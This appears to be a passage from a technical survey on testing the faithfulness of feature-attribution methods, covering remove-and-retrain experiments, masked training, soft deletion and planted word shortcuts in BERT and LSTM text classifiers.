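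Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much unfamiliar inputs can lower a model's accuracy. They trained ResNet-50, a common image network, on over a million ImageNet photographs, and it classified 76.68% of the test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of each test photograph's pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, so most of the first network's failure came from the unfamiliar input.

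### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues built this comparison into a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Use the original network to compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scored 10% of each image's pixels with the average colour. Do the same for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, which gives five damaged copies of the dataset.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each copy, five times over, and measure their accuracy on test images damaged in the same way.
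4. Repeat the process with random scores and with an edge filter, neither of which uses the network.

If an attribution finds the informative pixels, removing them should lower accuracy faster than removing random pixels. The table shows the percentage accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels, on ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs.

| Pixels removed first | ImageNet | Food | Birds |
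|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 76.7 | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| Random | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Edge filter | 65.9 | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Plain gradient | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 75.7 | 59.8 |
| SmoothGrad on integrated gradients | 69.8 | 82.9 | 64.5 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on plain gradients | 11.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad on plain gradients | 10.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 |

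The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient variant that blocks negative signals passing back through the network) all did worse than random removal, although all three had appeared to work without retraining. Guided backpropagation slightly beat random removal when only 10% of the pixels were removed, but on ImageNet this meant an accuracy of 72.3%, against 72.7% for random removal.

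The methods failed partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by their signed scores, which put pixels that counted strongly against the class among the last to be removed. Squaring the scores before ranking them made all three methods slightly better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad brought much larger gains. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared scores from 15 noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of the scores across the copies. The two are closely related, since the average square equals the variance plus the square of the average. Both tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image. Hooker and colleagues had no explanation for this.

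An attribution map may therefore do well on ROAR partly because it is smooth. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a separate ROAR experiment on small photographs. With DeepSHAP, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. GradCAM, which draws coarse heatmaps from a late layer of the network, did much better than these three methods and slightly better than the paper's own method, InputIBA. InputIBA matched GradCAM once its maps were smoothed. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a retrained network can often fill in scattered holes but not a missing region.

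### A retrained network is a different network

ROAR explains one network but measures the accuracy of others. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the original network very probably used the removed pixels too. If accuracy does not drop, the removed pixels may have been useless, or the remaining pixels may have carried the same information.

The second possibility is a serious problem when looking for spurious features. Suppose every training photograph of a class contains both an object and a watermark, and the original network uses only the watermark. A faithful attribution highlights the watermark, and ROAR removes it. The new network learns to recognise the object instead, so accuracy stays high and the faithful attribution gets a poor score. An unfaithful attribution that highlights the object can also get a good score if the object is the better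 clue, because removing it lowers the new network's accuracy even though the original network ignored it. Trained networks do ignore usable evidence, as Zhang and colleagues showed with a network trained on images with objects at the centre and edge.

Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration on artificial data has the same weakness. Each example has 16 features,

$$x = \tfrac{1}{10}\,a z + d\,\eta + \tfrac{1}{10}\,\epsilon,$$

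and the label depends on whether $z$ is positive. Only the first four entries of $a$ are nonzero, so only four features carry any signal. The noise $\eta$ affects all 16. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed the 12 signal-free features first, as the worst possible ranking would. The original model's accuracy fell quickly, but with retraining it held until all 12 were gone. They conclude that deletion without retraining wrongly rewards a bad ranking.

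But the original model did use those 12 features. The best linear weights are proportional to

$$a - \frac{a\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert^2 + 0.01}\,d,$$

which is generally nonzero even where $a$ is zero. The model uses the signal-free features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it, as the earlier example used the background's brightness to correct for lighting. Deleting them damages its predictions because it relied on them. ROAR correctly finds that the data contain enough information without these features, but a developer checking for a shortcut needs to know what this particular model does.

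### Recomputing the explanation after each removal

In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted ROAR to text and changed it to deal with redundancy. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", masking "great" leaves "liked", which is enough to show that the review is positive. An attribution that correctly gave "liked" a low score, because the original model didn't need it, would look unfaithful under ROAR. In their recursive version, the experimenter masks the top 10% of words, retrains the model, uses it to compute new attributions, and masks the next 10%. If the retrained model relies on "liked", a faithful method should now rank it near the top.

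On the artificial data above, recursive ROAR matched the result of removing the features in the correct order, while ordinary ROAR did not. On real text from the long hospital summaries, the plain gradient appeared faithful only under recursive ROAR. Hooker and colleagues had considered recomputing the attributions but thought it unnecessary for deep networks.

Madsen and colleagues plot performance against the share of words masked and measure the area between this curve and the curve for random masking. The score is this area divided by the largest possible area, which would occur if performance fell to its fully masked level as soon as masking began. A negative score means the explanation did worse than random masking. They tested the LSTM and datasets from Jain and Wallace's work on attention, as well as RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. The table gives some of the scores as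 percentages.

| Dataset and model | Attention | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, LSTM | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| Film reviews, RoBERTa | – | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| Does one sentence follow from another, LSTM | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| Does one sentence follow from another, RoBERTa | – | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| Diabetes in hospital summaries, LSTM | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
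| Diabetes in hospital summaries, RoBERTa | – | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |

Integrated gradients was the worst method on the sentence-pair task for the LSTM but the best for RoBERTa. Attention was among the best methods for the LSTM on almost every dataset, contrary to the 2019 results. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so they don't recommend any single method for general use.

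Retraining also creates a new clue, which Madsen and colleagues call class leakage. Suppose the experimenter explains each review's true label and masks "bad" wherever it was evidence for a negative label. If "bad" then remains only in positive reviews, the retrained model can treat it as a sign of a positive review, and performance may rise as more words are masked. Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful. Recursion reduces leakage but does not eliminate it.

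Recursion does not answer the main objection either. In the watermark example, the first round would remove the watermark and the second, using the new network, would remove the object. Accuracy would then fall, and the attribution method would deserve some credit. But the score measures the method across a series of networks. Madsen and colleagues accept this, writing that they evaluate an architecture and not a specific trained model.

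### Training the model on masked inputs

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reject part of the argument for ROAR. They write that when a given trained model's confidence falls, there is no doubt that replacing the features caused it. Training on the damaged inputs to make them familiar would produce a different model.

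Hase and colleagues' own objection is that the explanation depends on arbitrary details of training. A classifier might learn the sentiment of single words without ever being trained on the mask token. Occlusion compares its output for "dreadful" with its output for the mask token, but no training example determined the second output, which depends largely on the random initial parameters and on settings such as the learning rate. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, so Hase and colleagues call explanations of this kind "socially misaligned".

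They therefore train the model on masked inputs. Every batch contains each text twice, once intact and once with a random 50% to 95% of its words hidden, both with the same label. Over six datasets, this lowered accuracy on normal text by an average of 0.7 percentage points and raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between ways of hiding a word. In ordinary models, mask tokens and blocked attention had reduced accuracy the least, and replacing words with zero vectors had reduced it by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens did.

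Hase and colleagues also search for explanations directly. Their parallel local search starts from ten random sets of words. It repeatedly tries a similar set it has not yet tested and keeps it if the chosen faithfulness score improves. Every method could use up to about 1,000 passes through the model. The table gives results in percentage points for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

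| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary model | Sufficiency, masked training | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model | Comprehensiveness, masked training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| Best of many random sets | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| Parallel local search | −1.7 | 14.2 | 88.0 | 86.2 |

In the ordinary model, trying random sets of words turned up a few words that left the model more confident than the full text did, which made sufficiency negative. After masked training, the best random sets no longer reached that level of confidence. Hase and colleagues infer that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find words that push confidence towards 0 or 1. Random search also did worse on comprehensiveness after masked training, with its score falling from 55.8 to 31.6 on yes-or-no questions about a passage. Parallel local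 search was the only method that consistently beat random search.

These results also weaken the case for judging attributions by such scores. LIME did worse on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons than random search, which only tries sets of words and keeps the best. Random search scores better because it optimises the score directly, which need not make its explanations more faithful.

Masked training also has a drawback for anyone checking an existing model, because it produces a new model that may have different shortcuts. A copy of a review that keeps one word in twenty may contain an actor's name and little else, but it still has the review's label. Training on many such copies could plausibly teach the model to use the name to predict the label.

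*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) combines masked training with the recursive test. Once the model has been fine-tuned on masked text, the experimenter can mask the highest-ranked words, recompute the attribution and repeat without retraining, so every measurement comes from the same model. At each step, a separate check tests whether the masked text still resembles the training data. The paper argues that occlusion is valid only for models trained in this way.

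### Removing less at a time

Instead of changing the model, Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, make the damage milder. They leave every word in place and set random entries of its embedding to zero:

$$x_i' = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_i \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(q_i).$$

Here $e_i$ is a string of ones and zeros, and $q_i$ is the chance that an entry is kept. For soft sufficiency, $q_i$ equals the word's attribution $a_i$, and for soft comprehensiveness it equals $1 - a_i$. A word with an attribution of 0.7 therefore keeps about 70% of its embedding in the first test and loses about 70% in the second. The soft scores depend on how large each attribution is, whereas the ordinary scores treat all the top words alike.

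Zhao and Aletras compared the two kinds of score by diagnosticity, the chance that a score rates a real method's explanation above a random one. Over four datasets and five attribution methods, the soft versions raised diagnosticity from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. They did better in 16 of 18 comparisons, but the figures are still low, and even soft sufficiency rated the real explanation higher in fewer than half of the pairs. Ties may explain part of this, since the versions used here count every negative change as zero.

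The choice between hard and soft deletion also changed which attribution method looked best. DeepLIFT's explanations beat random ones more often than any other method's under soft comprehensiveness (0.561), but ranked second to last under hard comprehensiveness (0.372). Even with soft deletion, an embedding with most of its entries set to zero is an unfamiliar input. The section on language models' answers describes a 2026 correction to the soft scores.

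*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) combines milder removal with extra training. The method fine-tunes a copy of the model once, on inputs with up to a fraction $\beta$ of their features randomly removed. To test an explanation, it removes a random subset of the explanation's top features, never more than a fraction $\beta$ of all the features in the input. If an image has 1,000 pixels, $\beta$ is 0.1, and an explanation names 400 pixels, the test removes at most 100 of those 400, chosen at random, and averages over many such choices. Because the fine-tuning uses no attributions, the masks cannot leak the label to the model as they can in ROAR, where the shape of the missing region may show what the object was.

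Zheng and colleagues tested the scores by mixing increasing amounts of noise into an explanation, assuming that more noise makes it less faithful. A good score should rank the versions from least to most noisy. The table shows how well each score ranked them when the most important pixels were removed, where −1 means the correct order and 1 the reverse. The third column uses partial removal without fine-tuning.

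| Explanation and images | Full removal | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| GradCAM, CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| GradCAM, Tiny ImageNet | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

For GradCAM on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, ROAR ranked the noisiest explanations as the best. Leakage could explain this, because GradCAM highlights a compact region, and a retrained network can learn the outline left when that region is removed. Noise breaks up the outline. F-Fidelity was the only score to get the order mostly right. In the other three rows, partial removal alone did just as well, so the fine-tuning helped in only one of the four cases. On short film-review sentences with an LSTM, even full removal recovered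 the correct order when averaged over all removal levels. The damage done by unfamiliar inputs evidently varies a lot between models and datasets.

The noise test also depends on the original GradCAM map being faithful, because adding noise to an unfaithful map may not make it worse. F-Fidelity's fine-tuned copy differs from the developer's model, although it should be much closer to it than a model trained from scratch.

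### Agreement and validity

In August 2026, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turned the problem into a requirement on how developers train models. The team works at Guide Labs, and Andreas Madsen had also led the work on recursive ROAR. Their definition of faithfulness has two conditions. The first, agreement, requires an attribution to predict the effect of an intervention, such as masking a word, before anyone carries it out:

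$$\lvert \Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta} \ell \rvert \le \xi,$$

where $\Delta\ell$ is the observed change in the output's logit, $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ is the change that the attribution implies, and $\xi$ is the permitted error. The second, validity, requires that training has exposed the model to the states that the interventions produce.

They argue that gradient methods fail the first condition. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while a user usually wants to know what happens when a word is removed. The two effects match only if the model is roughly linear over that distance, which ordinary training doesn't ensure. Perturbation methods make the large change but fail the second condition, because most models weren't trained on inputs with zero vectors, random tokens or arbitrary masks.

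Their own model, Steerling-8B, has eight billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens to fill in masked words, so the mask token is a familiar input that marks a missing word. The model also routes its output through a layer of concepts, over 33,000 of which have human-readable labels. The contributions of the concepts and a leftover term add up exactly to each logit. On average, concepts accounted for 87.6% of the total size of these contributions, including unlabeled concepts that the model learned by itself. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven standard benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, scored between 48.2 and 67.3.

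The evidence is weaker for attributions to input words. Madsen and colleagues define a word's importance as the change in the logit when the mask token replaces it, which is occlusion with a baseline the model was trained on. But Steerling-8B's word scores come from integrated gradients, with the mask token's embedding as the baseline. Madsen and colleagues describe the path between the two embeddings as states the model was trained on, but in training the model receives either the mask or the word, never a blend. Integrated gradients also don't necessarily predict the effect of masking one word, as the example of $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ showed. The four interpretability measures that Madsen and colleagues track as the model grows all concern concepts, so none of them tests whether the word scores agree with the effect of masking.

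The concept scores could still hide a spurious feature. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. Its score would correctly predict the effect of switching the concept off, but a developer reading the label would not learn that gender had influenced the output.

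## Planted word shortcuts in text classifiers

Removal tests estimate which words a model relies on by measuring how it responds when words are removed. When researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, they know which words decide the prediction before they compute any attribution. Zhang and colleagues knew what their image network relied on because they built it by hand, but planted shortcuts work with models trained in the ordinary way. Bastings and colleagues, who published the "eastwood" comparison, planted shortcuts in the training data of BERT and an LSTM to test which attribution methods would reveal them to a developer.

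### Planting a shortcut and checking that the model uses it

The procedure has five steps:

1. Invent nonsense tokens that occur nowhere in the data, and a rule by which they decide the label.
2. Copy randomly chosen texts, insert the tokens at random positions, and label each copy by the rule, whatever the text says. Adding the copies makes the dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one model on this mixed data and another of the same kind on the original data.
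4. Test both on new texts that all contain the planted tokens.
5. Compute attributions for these texts and count how often the planted tokens come out on top.

In the fourth step, the models trained on mixed data got at least 99.7% of the texts right, and those trained on the original data got 50%. The 50% shows that nothing else in the texts predicts the label, so a model that is almost always right must be following the planted tokens. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so a normal test would not have exposed the shortcut.

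Bastings and colleagues used three rules to plant shortcuts. In the single-token rule, one token marks the negative class and another the positive class. In the token-in-context rule, either token sets the label only if a third token is also present. In the ordered-pair rule, two tokens must both be present, and the first one sets the label. For example, "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets a negative label because "zeroa" comes before "onea". Without "onea", the sentence would keep its positive label. For the last two rules, the training data also include texts that contain only one of the required tokens and keep their original label, which encourages the model to learn the whole rule. Real shortcuts can also depend on a combination of tokens. Classifiers of film reviews learn to rely on phrases such as "3 out of 10", in which "3" alone does not indicate the sentiment.

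The main measure is precision at $k$, where $k$ is the number of planted tokens in the rule:

$$p@k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(x) \cap G(x)|}{k}$$

Here $D$ is the set of test texts, $\mathrm{top}_k(x)$ contains the $k$ words with the highest attributions, and $G(x)$ contains the planted tokens. A method that always finds one token of a pair and misses the other scores 0.5. A second measure, mean rank, is how far down the list you have to read to find all the planted tokens.

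The texts were film-review sentences of about 20 tokens, full film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. The table gives the lowest and highest precision across the three datasets. Each figure comes from a single training run.

| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
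| Gradient, average | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 | 0.39–0.44 | 0.34–0.46 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| Integrated gradients, unknown-word token (LSTM) or mask token (BERT) as baseline | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 |

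The gradient's norm is the best method for BERT but among the worst for the LSTM. Gradient times input finds all the single-token shortcuts in the LSTM but misses many in BERT. Validating a method on one of these models therefore doesn't show that it works on the other.

### What the settings change

Both versions of the gradient start from the same derivatives, 768 per word in BERT. One takes their norm and the other takes their average, which lets positive and negative values cancel. A word with the derivatives (4, −3) has a norm of 5 and an average of 0.5, while a word with (1, 1) has a norm of 1.4 and an average of 1, so the two versions rank these words in opposite orders. The average also measures the effect of raising every entry of the embedding by the same small amount, which does not correspond to replacing the word with any other. Bastings and colleagues blame averaging for another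 group's poor result, in which attributions found single-token shortcuts only 12–13% of the time.

For the LSTM, the norm had a precision of about 0.5 on two-token rules, which means it usually found only one of the two tokens. With ordered pairs in short sentences, finding both meant going down to the 15th-ranked word on average, compared with the 17th for random scores.

On toxic comments, the gradient's norm had a precision of 0.54 for the token-in-context rule, which looks like a failure of the method. LIME with deleted words scored 0.96 on the same LSTM, so removing either token must usually have affected the model's output. Without the LIME result, the gradient's low score could also mean that the LSTM needed only one of the tokens. The accuracy check can't rule this out, because every test text contains the complete shortcut, and a model that ignored the context token would still score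 100%. The training texts with single tokens discourage such a model but don't exclude it.

Gradient times input scored poorly on BERT for a different reason. In short sentences, it ranked the single planted token first 29% of the time but 17th on average. Random scores ranked the token 11th on average in the LSTM's version of these sentences. In most of the remaining cases, gradient times input must therefore have ranked the token close to last, with a strongly negative score. It seems to have detected the token's importance but got the sign wrong, so a developer who sorted the words by absolute score might have found the token.

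Integrated gradients with a zero baseline had the same precision on BERT as gradient times input in all nine combinations of dataset and rule. This may be because BERT rescales each token's vector to a standard size at the start. If the attributions are for the vectors before rescaling, shrinking them towards zero leaves the output unchanged, and every point on the path from zero to the input gives the same ranking as the input. Gradient times input measures the effect of stretching a vector, so it would be close to zero for every word, and small errors could determine its sign.

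Other baselines gave different answers. The table shows integrated gradients' precision for BERT on short sentences.

| Baseline | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Mask token | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Padding token, which fills short texts up to a fixed length | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

The padding token was the best baseline for the single-token rule and the worst for the other two. Taking 1,000 steps along the path instead of 100 changed almost nothing, so these differences do not come from a poor approximation of the integral.

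Explaining the probability instead of the logit also changed integrated gradients, although it hardly affected the other gradient methods. If $f$ is the logit and $\sigma(f)$ the probability, then

$$\frac{\partial \sigma(f)}{\partial x_i} = \sigma(f)\bigl(1-\sigma(f)\bigr)\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

At a single point, the extra factor is the same for every word, so it can't change the ranking. Integrated gradients averages over many points, and the factor is close to zero wherever the model is almost certain. The probability version therefore gives most of its weight to the part of the path where the model is undecided. For single tokens in toxic comments, using the probability version lowered precision from 0.69 to 0.27 with the mask token as the baseline.

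LIME's precision depends on how many altered copies of the text it uses and how it hides words. For ordered pairs in full reviews, its precision on BERT was 0.44 with 100 copies, 0.70 with 1,000 and 0.71 with 3,000. LIME fits a coefficient for every word, and 100 copies are too few to estimate 200 coefficients reliably. More copies do not help once the remaining error comes from the linear fit or from how LIME hides words. For the token-in-context rule in short sentences, precision was 0.88 when LIME replaced hidden words with the unknown-word token, 0.62 when it used the mask token and 0.63 when it deleted them. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT handled the unknown-word token better because it had seen that token during fine-tuning. This fits Hase and colleagues' argument that explanations depend on replacements the model never learned to interpret. For the LSTM on toxic comments,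 however, deletion did better than the unknown-word token (0.96 against 0.85).

Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient's norm for checking whether a simple combination of words decides BERT's predictions. It is also the method that ranked "eastwood" first, which gives the developer some reason to take the name seriously. But every text in these tests contained a shortcut, so the results show how often a method misses a shortcut, but not how often it wrongly flags a word in a text without one.

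### Attention on words that decide the label

Adding a perfectly predictive token does not force a model to use it, since the original words may be predictive too. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, address this by changing labels across the whole dataset. In a two-class task, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then plant a cue that matches the new labels. A model that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, so a model that clearly exceeds this must be using the cue. With $r = 0.5$, the original text is useless for predicting the new labels, and the chance of labelling at least 970 of 1,000 test texts correctly without the cue is below $10^{-200}$.

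Zhou and colleagues used this method to test attention weights, which Bastings and colleagues left out. They gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. An LSTM with an attention layer reached over 97% accuracy. Since only the articles predicted the label, Zhou and colleagues expected them to receive nearly all of the attention. The articles received 8.6% of the attention and made up 7.9% of the words.

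In a harder version, the articles in one half of each review were all "a" or all "the" depending on the label, while those in the other half were all "a" or all "the" at random. When the second half was informative, attention weights over 11 training runs averaged 12.0% on the informative articles and about 12.6% on the uninformative ones. When the first half was informative, one model put all its attention on the informative articles, but this pattern did not persist when Zhou and colleagues trained the model ten more times.

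These results are stronger evidence against attention than Jain and Wallace's correlations, because the correct answer doesn't come from another attribution method. But they support the same explanation, that an LSTM spreads the information from a few words across many vectors.

Zhou and colleagues also tested models that first select some of a text's words and then classify it from those alone. When the reviews contained only informative articles, the selections were nearly perfect in most cases. When the reviews also contained uninformative articles, one type of model often selected those and missed informative ones. Such a selection contains the words that the prediction depends on, but it also includes useless words as reasons. Tests on photographs with planted cues also gave mixed results.

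Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers do a "dry run" before analysing a real model, by training one that is guaranteed to use a known feature and checking that their chosen method highlights it. The reversals between BERT and the LSTM suggest that the practice model should have the same architecture as the real one, and that the planted feature should resemble the shortcuts the developer is worried about.

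### What the methods highlight when there is nothing to find

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) studied the opposite case, in which no word is informative. They trained BERT and its successor ModernBERT on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so the models could do no better than guess. One dataset contained only full stops and commas, another mixed "table", "the" and full stops, and the third contained different punctuation marks in random order. Over ten training runs per model, an explanation method with no position bias should give its top score to each of the 20 positions about equally often.

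Kamp and colleagues measured the departure from an even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. For BERT, the plain gradient scored 0.39, 0.53 and 0.44 on the three datasets, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for LIME and 0.11 to 0.23 for integrated gradients. For ModernBERT on full stops and commas, the plain gradient reached 0.66, mostly because it favoured the first token. Some methods also favoured particular tokens regardless of position. For example, integrated gradients tended to select full stops over commas in ModernBERT. BERT's attributions generally had stronger position preferences than ModernBERT's, but weaker token preferences.

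Sufficiency and comprehensiveness showed none of this. For BERT and ModernBERT on the punctuation marks, both scores were close to zero for all six methods, because removing tokens hardly changed predictions that were already guesses.

The plain gradient is the most accurate method for finding planted tokens in BERT, but it also has the strongest position preference when there are none to find. These results are compatible because a token that decides the label can outweigh a mild preference for certain positions. However, a developer who sees the gradient highlight the first word of many texts cannot conclude from this that the model has learned a shortcut there.

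It is less clear how much of the preference comes from the method. Even a model trained on random labels may actually respond more to the first token than to the others. Kamp and colleagues argue that the model can't be the only cause, because different methods show different preferences on the same model. They also found that the method that differed most from the others usually had the strongest preference, and suggest that outlying explanations are more likely to be wrong. That is a weak rule for choosing a method, because in Bastings and colleagues' tests on BERT, the gradient's norm was right in many cases where most of the other methods were wrong.

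Kamp and colleagues also tested a task the models could learn, recognising statements about causes. Each positive text joined three sentences that all described a cause, and the dataset included all six possible orders. The models achieved F1 scores above 0.98. BERT's attributions still leaned slightly towards the last sentence, while ModernBERT's were more even overall, so a weaker position preference can persist even when there is a real signal.

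### Rarer and less reliable cues

Nonsense tokens that always match the label are an extreme case. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) instead planted the names of real actors in film reviews, one only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They then trained GPT-2, an early generative language model, to classify the reviews. When 0.3% of the training reviews contained the names, inserting the "negative" actor into positive reviews lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 54.3%. At 1%, the model misclassified every review with a name that contradicted its label. Even a name that matched the label only 80% of the time, and appeared in 0.1% of the reviews, lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points.

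Shortcuts can therefore be much rarer than the tokens Bastings and colleagues planted and still do damage. Less extreme shortcuts also make the correct attribution less certain. If a name changes the prediction in only some reviews, we can't assume it should rank first in all of them.

Eshuijs and colleagues therefore gave the attribution methods an easier test. They put either the planted name or a random name into each of 1,000 positive reviews and checked whether each method gave the planted name larger absolute scores. LIME separated the two kinds of name better than integrated gradients at every frequency tested. A new method did about as well as LIME with one pass through the model instead of 3,000. It takes the attention components that most affect the label and multiplies each attention weight by what the word's vector would contribute to the label's score. Switching off those components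 reduced the average drop in accuracy from names that contradicted the review's label from 30 percentage points to 6, so they were responsible for most of the shortcut's effect. Accuracy on the original reviews changed by less than one point. Eshuijs and colleagues did not test the plain gradient, so it remains unknown whether its near-perfect results on BERT extend to rarer cues or to generative models.

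In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) use ordinary gendered words as cues instead of invented ones. They wrote 1,610 sentences in male, female and non-binary versions that differ only in words such as "she" and "her", and trained BERT to tell the versions apart. Only the words that differ predict the label, so a correct attribution should highlight them. The attribution methods did better when training also updated BERT's embedding layers.

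This standard describes the data, not the model. BERT learned associations between gender and other words, such as occupations, before it was given these sentences, and it may still use them. An attribution that correctly reflected this would score lower, even though it would reveal the kind of bias people want attributions to find. Wilming and colleagues accept that correctness, as they define it, is only one possible goal of an explanation. Planted nonsense tokens are less realistic, but the accuracy check gives better evidence that the model relies on them.

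### Testing a suspected shortcut

Many real shortcuts are not single words at all. In natural language inference, a model decides whether a first sentence (the premise) implies a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Models for this task tend to answer "implies" when the sentences share many words. Highlighting the shared words would not tell a developer that the overlap is what matters. *UNMASK* tests such patterns without using attributions. Its check on counterexamples is only one stage of a longer procedure:

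1. GPT-4o reads training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a label in one part of the training data and again in another. For the inference task, this reduced 625 proposals to 10.
3. The counterexample check removes patterns that do not make the model predict the associated label more often on texts where that label is wrong.
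4. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping the true label. The line of code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model labels the edited text without seeing the intended answer.
5. A pattern counts as a shortcut if the edits lower the model's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

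The procedure confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows five of them. The odds ratio is how many times higher the odds of the label are when the pattern is present.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited texts | Change for BERT, points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Implies | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
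| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neither | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradicts | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradicts | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradicts | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

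All ten patterns had passed the counterexample check for both models, so using counterexamples alone would have attributed four more shortcuts to RoBERTa than the edits confirmed. A model can make more errors on texts with a certain pattern because those texts are unusual in some other way, and editing the pattern out helps show whether the pattern itself causes the errors.

The pattern in the last row had the strongest association with a label and failed for both models. *UNMASK* treats this as evidence that a strong association in the data need not lead to a shortcut. This is true in general, but the example does not establish it. Removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability almost as much as removing negation did, but the test used only 27 edited texts and, by the paper's calculation, had a 34% chance of detecting such an effect.

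The edits introduce some error. A human reviewer found that 45 of 50 edited inference examples kept their true label, counting borderline cases as failures. If an edit weakens a real contradiction, the model's probability for "contradicts" should fall even if the model uses no shortcut. In the worst case, if a tenth of the edits did this, they could lower the average probability by 10 points, more than the whole effect for negation. The borderline cases were mild, such as "never" becoming "rarely", so the real distortion is probably much smaller. Retraining BERT to rely less on the confirmed patterns raised its accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on a test set designed to make the word-overlap shortcut fail, which supports the finding for overlap.

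For film reviews, the procedure found patterns such as the presence of "excellent" or "worst", but the edits confirmed none of those that had enough examples to test. The average changes were below one percentage point. BERT may still use the word "excellent", because the edits had to preserve the sentiment, and BERT recognised the praise when it was expressed in other words. An attribution that highlights "excellent" in the original review may therefore be faithful, since it describes what the model used in that text, while the edit test measures whether the prediction depends on that particular wording.

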